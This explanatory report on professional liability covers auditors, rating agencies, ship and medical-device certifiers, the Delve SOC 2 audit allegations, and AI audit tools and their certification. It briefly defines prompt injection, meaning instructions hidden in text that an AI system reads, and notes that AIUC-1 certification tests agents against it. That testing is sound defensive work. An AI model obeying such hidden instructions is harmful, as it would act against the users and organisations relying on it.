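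Jagot found S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS all liable to the councils, and divided the loss equally among them. She rejected the argument that the councils had also been careless. An appeal court largely agreed in 2014, though it took a narrow view of when Australian statutes let a court divide losses in this way. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015), this was believed to be the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence.

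S&P had raised Cardozo's objection, arguing that it publishes ratings for the whole world to read. The lawyers Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, explain why the objection failed. S&P didn't know the investors' names, but it knew that they would be buyers of these notes, that there could be at most 80 of them, and how much the bank was issuing, so the liability, though large, wasn't indeterminate. The investors also couldn't reproduce the rating themselves, and the bank had hired S&P to have a rating to show them.

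Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would be so generous. English judges tend to expect a sophisticated investor to assess the risk of default itself or pay an adviser to do so. That expectation is reasonable for LGFS, which was a financial business. It is harder to see what a rural council should have done about a model that S&P's own staff didn't trust.

### Suing American auditors

American shareholders who sue auditors mostly allege fraud, which Cardozo's ruling still allowed. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets investors sue an auditor they have no contract with, but they have to prove that it intended to deceive them or was reckless. The US Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence isn't enough.

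These claims seldom succeed, but Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that Deloitte agreed in March 2026 to finalise a $34 million settlement, one of the largest in an auditor class action in a decade. Deloitte had audited Scana, a South Carolina energy company that abandoned two unfinished nuclear reactors in 2017. Scana's shareholders accused Deloitte of dismissing a whistleblower who had warned that the project would miss its deadlines, and of disregarding evidence that seemed to support the warning. Deloitte fought the case for six years before settling, and no court found that it had done anything wrong. It stood by its work and said it wanted to avoid the cost of more litigation.

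The accounting firm BDO faces a similar argument in Delaware. Investors say it approved a company's accounts after doing "either no audit or a sham audit". An audit report is legally a statement of opinion, so they have to show, among other things, that BDO didn't sincerely believe it. In December 2025 a federal judge let the claim continue (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2025). He reasoned that BDO allegedly knew which auditing standards required it to examine the transactions in question and didn't follow them.

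A second case against BDO, for negligence, concerns its audit of Platinum Partners, a $1 billion hedge fund that collapsed in 2016. Arbitrators found BDO negligent and awarded investors about $9 million. A New York judge upheld the award in January 2026, and BDO was still appealing in April. The investors' lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the case "chips away at that wall" of decisions protecting auditors. He may be right, because a fund's investors are easier to identify than everyone who might lend to a rubber importer. But American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, so the judge may have upheld this one without agreeing with it.

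### A cracked ship and a breast implant

The same problem arises with certifiers outside finance. In February 1986 a crack appeared in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, which was carrying lead and zinc from South America to Europe. A surveyor for Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a classification society that certifies that ships are sound, recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. After the shipowners objected to the expense, he allowed the ship to sail with temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but shipping law limited the shipowners' liability to about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued NKK for the rest.

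In the House of Lords' *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), four of the five judges held that NKK, a classification society, owed the cargo owners no duty of care, although everyone assumed for the purposes of the appeal that its surveyor had been careless. Lord Steyn, who gave the main reasons, said that international rules already divided the risk between cargo owners and shipowners, that both sides insured on that basis, and that a claim against NKK would upset that arrangement. NKK was also a non-profit body working for safety at sea, and he feared that liability would make such societies defensive or unwilling to inspect the worst ships. The cargo owners had not known that NKK was involved.

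Lord Lloyd dissented, for reasons that are hard to dismiss. He pointed out that the damage was physical, that the surveyor knew the cargo was on board, and that the same hole would sink both ship and cargo. The court had heard no evidence about what insurance would cost. He suspected that the shipping industry would welcome liability, because it was worried about the growing number of substandard classification societies.

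English law gives injured people more protection. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a home-built aircraft crashed, and the Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had certified it as fit to fly owed him a duty of care. The court refused to extend *Marc Rich* to personal injury.

The largest litigation against a certifier also concerns injury. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. By the time French inspectors found out in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. EU law required an independent body to approve and monitor PIP's quality system, and PIP had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to do it. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before each one.

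Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV and argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the necessary steps to investigate. The court also said the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when they could claim damages.

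National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's own claim later in 2017 because nothing had alerted TÜV to a problem. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the court accepted that a certifier can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV has always said that PIP deceived it too.

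EU rules on medical devices have since become stricter and now require surprise visits at least once every five years. They also apply to much diagnostic software, so if the tool that missed the tumour in Munich was certified, the patient might have a claim against the certifier as well as the vendor. To claim against the certifier, she would have to show that it had skipped a required check or ignored a warning.

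### Why some strangers win

The type of harm doesn't explain these results by itself, because the councils won after losing only money, and the cargo owners' claim failed even though they had lost physical property.

Whom the work was meant for explains more of these outcomes. ABN Amro commissioned the AAA rating to show to buyers of the notes, and EU law required PIP's certificate to protect patients. Parliament required Fidelity's audit for shareholders as a body, and Caparo used it for another purpose. *Marc Rich* fits less well, because NKK existed to protect life and property at sea. Lord Steyn treated this public role as a reason to protect NKK from claims, whereas the EU court treated TÜV's role as a reason to take patients' interests seriously.

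The difference is easier to accept considering how else the claimants could have protected themselves. Cargo owners insure their cargo, and a takeover bidder can send in its own accountants, but a woman choosing an implant can't cut it open and test the gel. By that measure, a patient who relies on a safety certificate has a better claim to an English court's sympathy than a bank that relies on an audit report.

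### When software does the checking

Using AI in an audit doesn't by itself change who can sue. Fidelity's auditors would have owed Caparo no greater duty if they had used software to check the ledgers. But a firm could change who can sue it by how it uses the software. If an audit firm gives a company's bank access to a system that answers questions about the audited accounts, the firm knows who is asking and perhaps which loan the bank is considering. That looks much more like the £2,000 investment than like a report in general circulation, and a standard disclaimer of responsibility to outsiders might not protect the firm.

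AI also changes what counts as a careful audit. Touche, Niven sampled 200 invoices because people had to read them. Software can compare every ledger entry with its supporting documents, and would probably have flagged the invented $706,843 at once. As such tools become common, auditors who rely on small samples will find it harder to argue that nobody could have done more.

The rules for auditors leave responsibility with people. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards that make the partner in charge of an audit responsible for its quality. Its standard on quality management lists automation bias among the things that can distort an auditor's judgement. The standard on evidence requires auditors to consider whether the information they use is relevant and reliable. S&P failed to do this with the 15% figure. The standard on documentation requires auditors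 to keep a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the work could follow.

In June 2025 the FRC published guidance on AI that works through a hypothetical tool and explains what to document about it, but adds no new requirements. A review published at the same time found that the six largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't know whether its tool improves audits will have trouble convincing a court that relying on it was reasonable.

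In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies and holds the partner leading each audit responsible for it. Its amended standards on analysing data with technology apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. They require auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company passes on from outside sources. An auditor who uses software to pick out items for investigation must also consider whether those items point to a misstatement, a weak control or a risk that the original plan missed. The amendments don't mention specific kinds of AI, but they plainly cover tools that flag suspicious entries.

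### A log of ignored warnings

The accountants in *Ultramares* said they couldn't recall whether they had looked at the 17 invoices, but software usually keeps a record. If the log shows that a tool flagged the $706,843, and that an auditor opened the warning and closed it four seconds later without a note, the auditor's client has strong evidence of negligence.

A log may also be good evidence of recklessness, because it can show both that the auditor received a specific warning and that nobody followed it up. In *Ultramares* a jury could infer fraud because the auditors had been put on their guard and did nothing, and Scana's shareholders made much the same complaint about the response to the whistleblower. The Delaware ruling against BDO suggests that knowing what a standard requires and not doing it can be enough to get a claim started.

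An ignored warning is weaker evidence against an auditor when the tool gave many others. Suppose it flags 4,000 entries and three are fraudulent. An auditor who ranked them by risk, investigated the top 400 and recorded why has a respectable defence even if the three were further down the list, but one who closed all 4,000 in an afternoon does not. Cardozo warned about "the wisdom that is born after the event", and a jury that sees only the warnings that mattered is likely to judge with that hindsight. For that reason, the auditor's lawyer should put all 4,000 in evidence.

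The log may be the best evidence, but American investors may have trouble getting it. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, they generally can't demand documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The complaint must therefore contain specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before investors can see the log. They often take those facts from regulators, but the PCAOB and the Securities and Exchange Commission brought only 39 enforcement cases against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government.

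In England the log would not overcome Caparo, because proving carelessness doesn't establish a duty of care. A party that relied on the report could try a claim for deceit, which needs no such duty. It would have to show that the auditor intended people like the claimant to rely on the report, and either knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. A log of warnings closed unread would help show that the auditor didn't care, though most judges would want more evidence before calling an accountant dishonest.

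The rules limit firms that might be tempted to keep fewer records. PCAOB standards require auditors to document information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters, and to keep the file for seven years. UK standards require them to record how they dealt with such contradictions. A firm could still set its tool to raise fewer warnings. That might be sensible if most warnings are false alarms, but the firm should write down its reasons, because a claimant's expert will ask who changed the setting and why.

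## What goes wrong when software prepares the audit?

An accountant who audits a company's books usually starts from records that the company made for its own purposes. In a security audit, one piece of software may write the company's policies, collect the evidence that staff follow them, and introduce the company to its auditor. This saves a lot of clerical work, but a false statement in the software's templates can appear in both a policy and the evidence for it, and an auditor who compares the two will find that they match.

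### How a SOC 2 report is made

Companies that hold other businesses' data, such as payroll processors and cloud providers, have to convince their customers that the data is safe. They can't let every customer inspect their systems, so they hire an accounting firm to examine the systems once, then show the firm's report to customers who need it. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for it, and most state boards of accountancy allow only licensed CPA firms to do the work, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*.

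The company first decides which system the report will cover. Security is always included, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It then describes the system and lists its controls, the measures it takes to protect the data. Its managers state in writing that the description is fair and the controls are adequate. The auditor works out what could go wrong, chooses tests and samples, examines the evidence and gives an opinion.

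A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically between three months and a year. Suppose a company says that it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the auditor checks that the company has a workable procedure for this. For a Type II report on January to June, the auditor might pick 10 of the 40 people who left and compare each person's last day with the date their account was closed. If two of the 10 kept their access for a month, the auditor should include that in the report.

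A Type II report is therefore much more useful to a customer. A company that starts from nothing can't honestly get one in two weeks, because its controls have to run for a while before anyone can test how well they worked. The auditor gives an opinion, which can be clean or qualified, rather than a pass or fail, and even a clean report can list exceptions. Vendors often promise "compliance", but Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that the term is never used in SOC 2 examinations.

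The auditor has to be independent of the company, in fact and in appearance. An auditor who wrote the company's password policy would be reviewing their own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. Grant Thornton warns that the same threat can arise when a CPA firm goes into business with a platform and bases its examination on what the platform generates.

### The platform's part

A compliance platform can help at every stage without harming the audit, and at every stage it can also go too far.

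| Stage | Useful help | Going too far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing policies | Drafts for the company to adapt | Drafts describing things the company doesn't do |
| Gathering evidence | Pulling settings and logs directly from the company's systems | Supplying the evidence itself, or charging the auditor to see it |
| Finding an auditor | Introducing firms that know the software | Providing most of a firm's clients |
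| Testing | Organising the evidence for the auditor | Setting the deadline or drafting the conclusions |
| Agreeing the fee | Making the auditor's work quicker | Selling the audit in a package and setting its price |
| Publicising the result | Hosting a web page about the company's security | Promising a clean report before anyone has tested anything |

Most of the warnings in the last column come from ethics guidance the AICPA issued in April 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains that the auditor must set the fee and tell the client in writing about any payment that amounts to a referral fee. Non-disparagement agreements between auditor and platform are also a problem, because they can stop the auditor from telling the client that something is wrong. An auditor who can't follow the professional standards under an arrangement should leave it.

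The rules bind the auditor but not the platform, which is a software company, just as the surveyors' rules on AI don't bind the vendors of valuation tools. Instead, the AICPA holds the auditor responsible for some of what the platform does. For example, if a platform advertises a "100% pass rate" for an auditor's work, the auditor may be breaking the rules on misleading advertising.

Referrals seem to be the most serious of these problems. An auditor who annoys a platform may lose most of their practice, rather than the one fee they would lose by annoying a single client. The platform has promised hundreds of customers a quick result and doesn't want an auditor who finds problems. So the auditor may be independent of the company named in the report and still depend on the platform that prepared the evidence.

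### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023 by Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, sold a compliance platform that it said used AI to prepare companies for security audits in days. The start-up investor Y Combinator backed the company, which raised $32 million in July 2025.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers accused the company of faking the results (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver said that someone had emailed a few hundred customers a couple of months earlier to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. By DeepDelver's account, the writer and people at other customers then compared notes and examined the leaked reports.

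The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that the reports were nearly identical across customers. DeepDelver says more than 99% of customers in the previous six months went through one of two audit firms, which signed whatever they received. Delve allegedly described these auditors as American when they mostly operated from India.

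DeepDelver also describes using the product. The public web page about a customer's security was complete before the customer had done any work, and it listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that never took place. The platform supplied board minutes, three ready-made security incidents and the same ten risks for everyone, and customers only had to accept them. Most of the connections to other software were forms for uploading screenshots. DeepDelver found almost no AI in the product apart from a chatbot, and more than half of the chatbot's answers were that the evidence in the platform was insufficient. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included, once the customer mentioned a competitor.

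Delve replied on its blog on 20 March that the post was "misleading" and "contains a number of inaccurate claims", The American Bazaar reported. *Too Sassy for Compliance*, a blog post by jcmunera, reports that Delve said only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that its templates are ordinary starting points which customers are responsible for reviewing. In a video on 3 April, the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik said the posts mixed invented claims with "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context.

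Some of this dispute is easier to settle than the two sides suggest. Similar reports prove little by themselves, because companies that use the same software will have similar controls and the standards dictate much of an auditor's wording. Even a draft that already says "no exceptions noted" could be an innocent template, if somebody then ran the tests and would have changed the words if they had found exceptions. The auditors' working papers would show whether anyone ran them. Identical sample sizes at companies of very different sizes would be harder to explain, and so would a conclusion saved before the evidence it refers to.

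DeepDelver published the leaked reports, so other people can check part of the story, and describes the product in more detail than someone who had never used it could. But DeepDelver is anonymous, has an obvious grievance and can't be cross-examined. The most serious claim is that named managers knowingly took part in fraud, and a collection of similar documents can't establish what they knew.

### From Y Combinator to the courts

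Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April. Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026) reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed the decision, and that Kocalar described it as "parting ways". The decision doesn't show that the allegations were true, because an investor can drop a company for many other reasons, including embarrassment.

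Kaushik did publicly concede that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global UDLAP, part of a Mexican university. Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. That amounts to admitting that some of the auditors weren't good enough, but not that Delve wrote their conclusions. A company that had merely chosen its auditors badly might have done the same. Accorp, one of the two firms that DeepDelver named, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. A SOC 2 report carries the name of the firm that signed it, so the leaked reports should at least show which firms were named.

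The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It says in *System and Organization Controls* that it will act against members who broke professional standards and that it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators. It doesn't threaten to act against the vendor and has no obvious power to do so.

Software-prepared audits have also changed how accountants inspect each other. American firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a selection of their files. A single SOC 2 file can look good even if the firm has issued a hundred copies of it. Since May 2026, reviewers who find warning signs, such as implausibly short timetables, may compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work counts as "nonconforming", according to Journal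 of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. That can lead to a bad review and compulsory follow-up. The AICPA has since proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, Journal of Accountancy reports, but better criteria won't help much unless auditors test against them.

Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at a company that was never its customer. In March 2026 hackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a free software library that many AI companies use, and released two malicious versions that were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to help train AI models, was among the companies affected, and another group of hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data. ComplianceHub.Wiki counted five proposed class actions within a week. In one of them, *White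 and Beltran v Mercor*, the plaintiffs also sued Berrie AI, which makes LiteLLM, and Delve, which had helped LiteLLM obtain its security certifications.

The amended complaint, filed in a federal court in Texas on 5 April, alleges at least 494 fabricated reports with conclusions written in advance. It probably isn't independent support for DeepDelver, because according to CorrMag it says that a "whistleblower" exposed misconduct at Delve. The complaint also treats LiteLLM's decision to drop Delve and seek new certifications as an implicit acknowledgement that the old ones were inadequate, but a sensible company would have done that as soon as the accusations became public, whether or not it believed them. ComplianceHub.Wiki stresses that the allegations are unproven and that no court has found any of the defendants liable.

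### Who would be liable if it were true?

This case is invented, to avoid assuming that the allegations against Delve are correct. A clinic in Ohio is choosing a company to manage its appointments. It reads in a SOC 2 report that an auditor tested the company's laptops and found them all encrypted. But the platform wrote that result in advance, and the auditor signed it without testing anything. A thief later steals an unencrypted company laptop containing the clinic's patient records, and the clinic spends $300,000 on lawyers, letters to patients and credit monitoring.

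Under American law, a liar is generally liable to anyone it had reason to expect would act on the lie. Companies commission SOC 2 reports for their customers to act on, so the clinic could sue the platform even though the two have no contract and the clinic's loss is purely financial. The appointments company could sue too, and a liability cap in the platform's terms probably wouldn't protect the platform from a claim for its own fraud.

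The platform's best defence, which Delve has given in public, is that it supplies drafts and an independent auditor decides. CoreLogic defeated a discrimination claim with a similar argument about landlords. The defence is strong if the auditors really do decide, but close to worthless if the platform wrote their conclusions. It also doesn't cover the web page advertising the company's security, because no auditor signs that page.

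The clinic would have an easier claim against the auditor. Ohio follows section 552 for accountants, so the clinic must belong to the limited group the report was meant for. Journal of Accountancy notes that SOC 2 reports are restricted to specified readers who know enough about the company's system to understand them. Auditors include that restriction to exclude strangers, but it helps the clinic here because the report is meant for customers assessing a supplier. The clinic also used the report for its proper purpose, unlike the bidder in *Caparo*, so an English court might well find that the auditor owed it a duty too.

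The auditor could argue that the company lied to it, because the managers signed a statement that their controls worked, and that an audit offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. This defence should succeed if the working papers show that somebody chose some laptops and looked at them. An auditor who tested nothing had no basis for an opinion, and American juries have been able to treat that as evidence of fraud since *Ultramares*. An honest but slightly careless auditor would also point out that the report covers a sample of controls over a past period, and that the laptop might have been bought the following week.

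The appointments company has probably promised the clinic by contract that it encrypts its laptops. If so, it has broken that promise under both American and English law, no matter who told it that everything was in order. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) similarly warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable.

The company has a much better defence against an accusation of fraud, because it can say that it believed a platform and an auditor it had paid for their expertise. DeepDelver's own account shows how easily a company can lose that defence. The writer's employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and won contracts with the help of a web page that overstated its security. Similarly, a manager who clicks "accept" on the minutes of a board meeting that never happened knows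 that the minutes are false.

DeepDelver exaggerates the risk that such companies face criminal liability under HIPAA, the US law on health records. The crime is knowingly obtaining or disclosing someone's health information illegally, which a company hasn't done merely by believing a bad audit report. Civil penalties for poor security are a more realistic worry, and even a genuine SOC 2 report doesn't rule them out.

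Finally, the clinic's patients might sue the clinic for choosing a careless supplier. The clinic can reply that, as careful buyers do, it asked for a report from a licensed firm and read it. That reply is weaker if the clinic saw only a badge on a website, or a Type I report on a different system. Journal of Accountancy suggests that readers ask whether the report fits the particular company, and whether the auditor did its own testing or mostly took the client's word. An American jury would probably expect a large hospital with its own security staff to ask those questions, and be more forgiving of a clinic with two doctors.

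In all these claims, the plaintiff has to connect the false report with the loss. That is easy for the clinic, because the report was wrong about encryption and the thief took an unencrypted laptop. It looks much harder in the LiteLLM case. The plaintiffs would have to show that an honest examination would have found the weakness that let the hackers in, and that LiteLLM would then have fixed it or Mercor would have stopped using the library. They were contractors for Mercor with no obvious reason to look at LiteLLM's certificates, so any claim based on reliance has to show that Mercor relied on them.

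### Why a weak audit sells

A company usually buys a SOC 2 report because a customer won't sign a contract without one. The company wants the report quickly and with nothing bad in it, and it chooses and pays the auditor. The customer may only want something to put in the supplier's file. Neither can easily tell whether a clean report came from a careful examination or a careless one, so a careful auditor has trouble charging more. A thorough examination also has a drawback for the company, which has to explain to its customers whatever the auditor finds.

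A weak audit usually harms people who weren't party to any of these contracts, such as those whose data is stolen in a break-in, and the harm often comes much later. If no break-in happens, nobody discovers that the auditor tested nothing.

Platforms strengthen these incentives by making speed their main selling point. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on these reports, says dozens of platforms now compete and that they dominate online searches for SOC 2 services. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman says any five reports from some providers are the same "with a different client logo". Both men work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, and the Journal of Accountancy belongs to the accountants' professional body, so these claims deserve some scepticism. The platforms answer that they make SOC 2 accessible to companies that couldn't otherwise afford it,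 which is true and useful. A start-up that automatically collects real evidence every day may well be better run than one that paid a well-known firm to review 30 screenshots.

Reputation ought to correct some of this, because a large customer can reject a report it doesn't trust, and then the company that paid for it has wasted its money. But this only works if customers read the reports, and the companies that most want a cheap report are probably those whose customers don't read them.

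### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. The state already required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator.

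The researchers took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for a different system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer pick one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers went back to some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
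4. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, where an auditor would put an invented number. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

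This is strong evidence that the old auditors weren't simply incompetent, since the same people measured accurately when they had a financial incentive to. It shows less clearly which part of the new system mattered, because every plant in the group got all the changes. The repeat measurements alone might account for most of the effect, and random assignment might achieve little without them.

Security audits have the same conflict, and the platforms arguably make it worse, because a plant in Gujarat could withhold only its own fee from an auditor, while a platform can steer away the fees of many clients. But the experiment depended on two things that SOC 2 lacks. The first was a regulator with the power to impose it. A SOC 2 report is voluntary and private, so nobody can assign the auditors. Large customers could agree to accept reports only from auditors they had picked and who were paid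 from a common fund, but that would take a lot of organising, and every buyer would be tempted to make an exception for a supplier it needed urgently.

The other was a chimney, where an engineer can take a reading with a probe and compare it with the auditor's. Some security controls are nearly as easy to recheck. Anyone with access can see whether a laptop is encrypted today or whether accounts require a second login step. Judging whether a company's overall approach to security suits its risks is much harder, and two competent auditors could disagree about it. A check in July may also reveal little about what happened in February, unless the system kept a log that nobody could edit. Software could help here, because a platform that records evidence automatically makes it easier to check the auditor afterwards.

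Peer review is the closest thing American accountants have to the engineers' visits, but the reviewers mainly read the auditor's files, whereas the engineers measured the smoke again. A firm also normally chooses and pays its own reviewer, which gives the reviewer the same conflict of interest as the auditor. The AICPA's new practice of comparing several files should catch the crudest copying. Repeating a random sample of the tests on the client's systems would catch more, and the Gujarat results suggest that auditors would behave better just from knowing this might happen.

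### Certifying the AI tool

If a trustworthy body tested the tools, a surveyor or a hospital would have less to find out alone. In October 2026 the AICPA announced an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems.

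AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, is probably the best guide to what this will involve. It dates from 2025 and is billed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover threats that older security standards leave out, such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Zeltser thinks the certificate's weight will depend on its structure, governance and whether the market accepts it.

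The process includes testing the AI system as well as reading the company's policies. KPMG (2026) announced that its tool aIQ Capture went through more than 900 technical tests for a certificate obtained in August 2026. The tests included hallucinations (confident false answers), conversations about high-risk subjects, harmful content and prompt injection. This is an advantage over a SOC 2 report on the same tool, which might establish that the company keeps its data secure without anyone testing the tool's answers.

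According to CFO Dive, the certified KPMG tool interviews the firm's own staff to record their expertise, so the certificate isn't evidence that KPMG's audits are accurate. Fieldguide (2026) has a more relevant certificate, which covers AI agents that accounting firms use in audits and advisory work. But testing whether an agent resists malicious instructions doesn't show whether it would notice $706,843 of invented sales.

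As with SOC 2, the company that wants the certificate hires the auditor. Schellman audited Fieldguide, and Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among the other firms in the scheme. The conflict of interest that was removed in Gujarat therefore remains. The AICPA's involvement doesn't remove it, since AICPA members will earn fees from the work.

AIUC has a financial reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks. When the company launched with $15 million from investors, Fortune reported that it planned to sell insurance for AI agents as well as build the system for auditing and certifying them. An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent and then covers it will lose money when the agent fails. That should make AIUC stricter, as long as it covers most of the agents it certifies and keeps a good part of the risk instead of passing it on to other insurers. The incentive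 would largely disappear if it earned mainly from certificates. One of its early backers was a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models run many such agents. That connection is worth knowing about, though it is no reason to think the tests are lenient.

In an English or American negligence case, a certificate would help a professional show care in choosing the tool. A surveyor who kept the certificate, read its scope and noted what it left out would have a good answer to a claim that they relied on the vendor's marketing. The certificate would help very little against the more common complaint that the surveyor signed a particular figure without checking it. A judge would probably agree with the KPMG executive who told CFO Dive that the firm's certificate is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't give "immunity from risks".

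A vendor could use the certificate to show that it had tested its product with reasonable care, provided the tests covered whatever went wrong. The certificate would help less in an EU product liability claim, because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. It might even hurt the vendor's defence there, because advertising a safety certificate gives the public reason to expect a safer product. The test results could also become evidence, including any first-time failures that the vendor never fixed properly.

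A certificate also goes out of date quickly, since a vendor may replace the model inside its tool several times a year. In the main example, a certificate for the valuation tool wouldn't have covered the risk that it would value a £400,000 house at £500,000 unless somebody had compared its valuations with real sale prices. The lender's lawyer would ask the surveyor whether anyone had made that comparison, and the surveyor ought to know the answer before signing.

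## How is the loss divided, and will insurance pay?

The lender in the example lost £110,000, having lent £450,000 and got £340,000 back. Even if it proves that the surveyor was careless, it may not recover all of that. An English court will work out what loss the mistake caused, exclude any loss that the valuation was never meant to prevent, and reduce the damages if the lender was careless too. The surveyor can then try to recover part of the damages from the AI vendor. The money to pay them usually has to come from an insurer.

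### Causation when nobody knows why the tool was wrong

The lender can prove that the loss would not have happened "but for" the surveyor's mistake even if nobody knows why the tool arrived at £500,000. It only has to show what a competent surveyor would have reported. If recent sales pointed to £400,000, a proper check would have produced a figure near that, and the lender would not have lent £450,000.

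The tool's workings matter more when the surveyor sues the vendor, because the surveyor has to show that careful work by the vendor would have produced a different figure. If the vendor loaded the wrong floor areas, an expert can run the tool again with the right ones. Mills & Reeve report that the UKJT expects experts to run such experiments, for instance by changing the prompts. Some models give a different answer each time, so the expert may have to run the tool several hundred times. The surveyor only has to prove that a lower figure was more likely than not. The vendor must also have kept the version that valued the house.

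A patient who sues a vendor over a missed tumour has to show that the radiologist would have acted on a correct warning. Doctors in the diagnostic trials often ignored correct advice, so the vendor can argue that a better tool would have made no difference. A record of how often that radiologist follows the tool's warnings would help to show whether that is true.

She also has to show that earlier treatment would probably have worked. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor carelessly dismissed a lump that turned out to be cancer, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the patient's claim for the lost chance because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. English law is more favourable to a client whose lawyer ruins a lawsuit by citing invented cases, since a court can award a percentage of what the client might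 have won.

A vendor may argue that the professional's signature broke the chain of causation. An ordinary failure to notice an error usually doesn't break it, but knowingly signing a wrong figure might. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024) warns that if the law treated an AI system as an independent agent, people could avoid liability by using one. Under the UKJT's view, developers and deployers are liable for most of an AI system's foreseeable autonomous acts, which would largely prevent this.

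### Material contribution

When several parties are careless, English law may accept proof that a defendant materially contributed to the damage. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this rule applies when several breaches combine to cause one harm, but none of them was necessary or sufficient for it. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why the rule shouldn't apply to AI.

*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. With only two plants, the ordinary test might be enough, because the river might have stayed below the threshold without either plant's waste. The rule is more useful if there are three plants and any two would have done the damage,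 because each plant's owner can argue that the other two would have caused it anyway.

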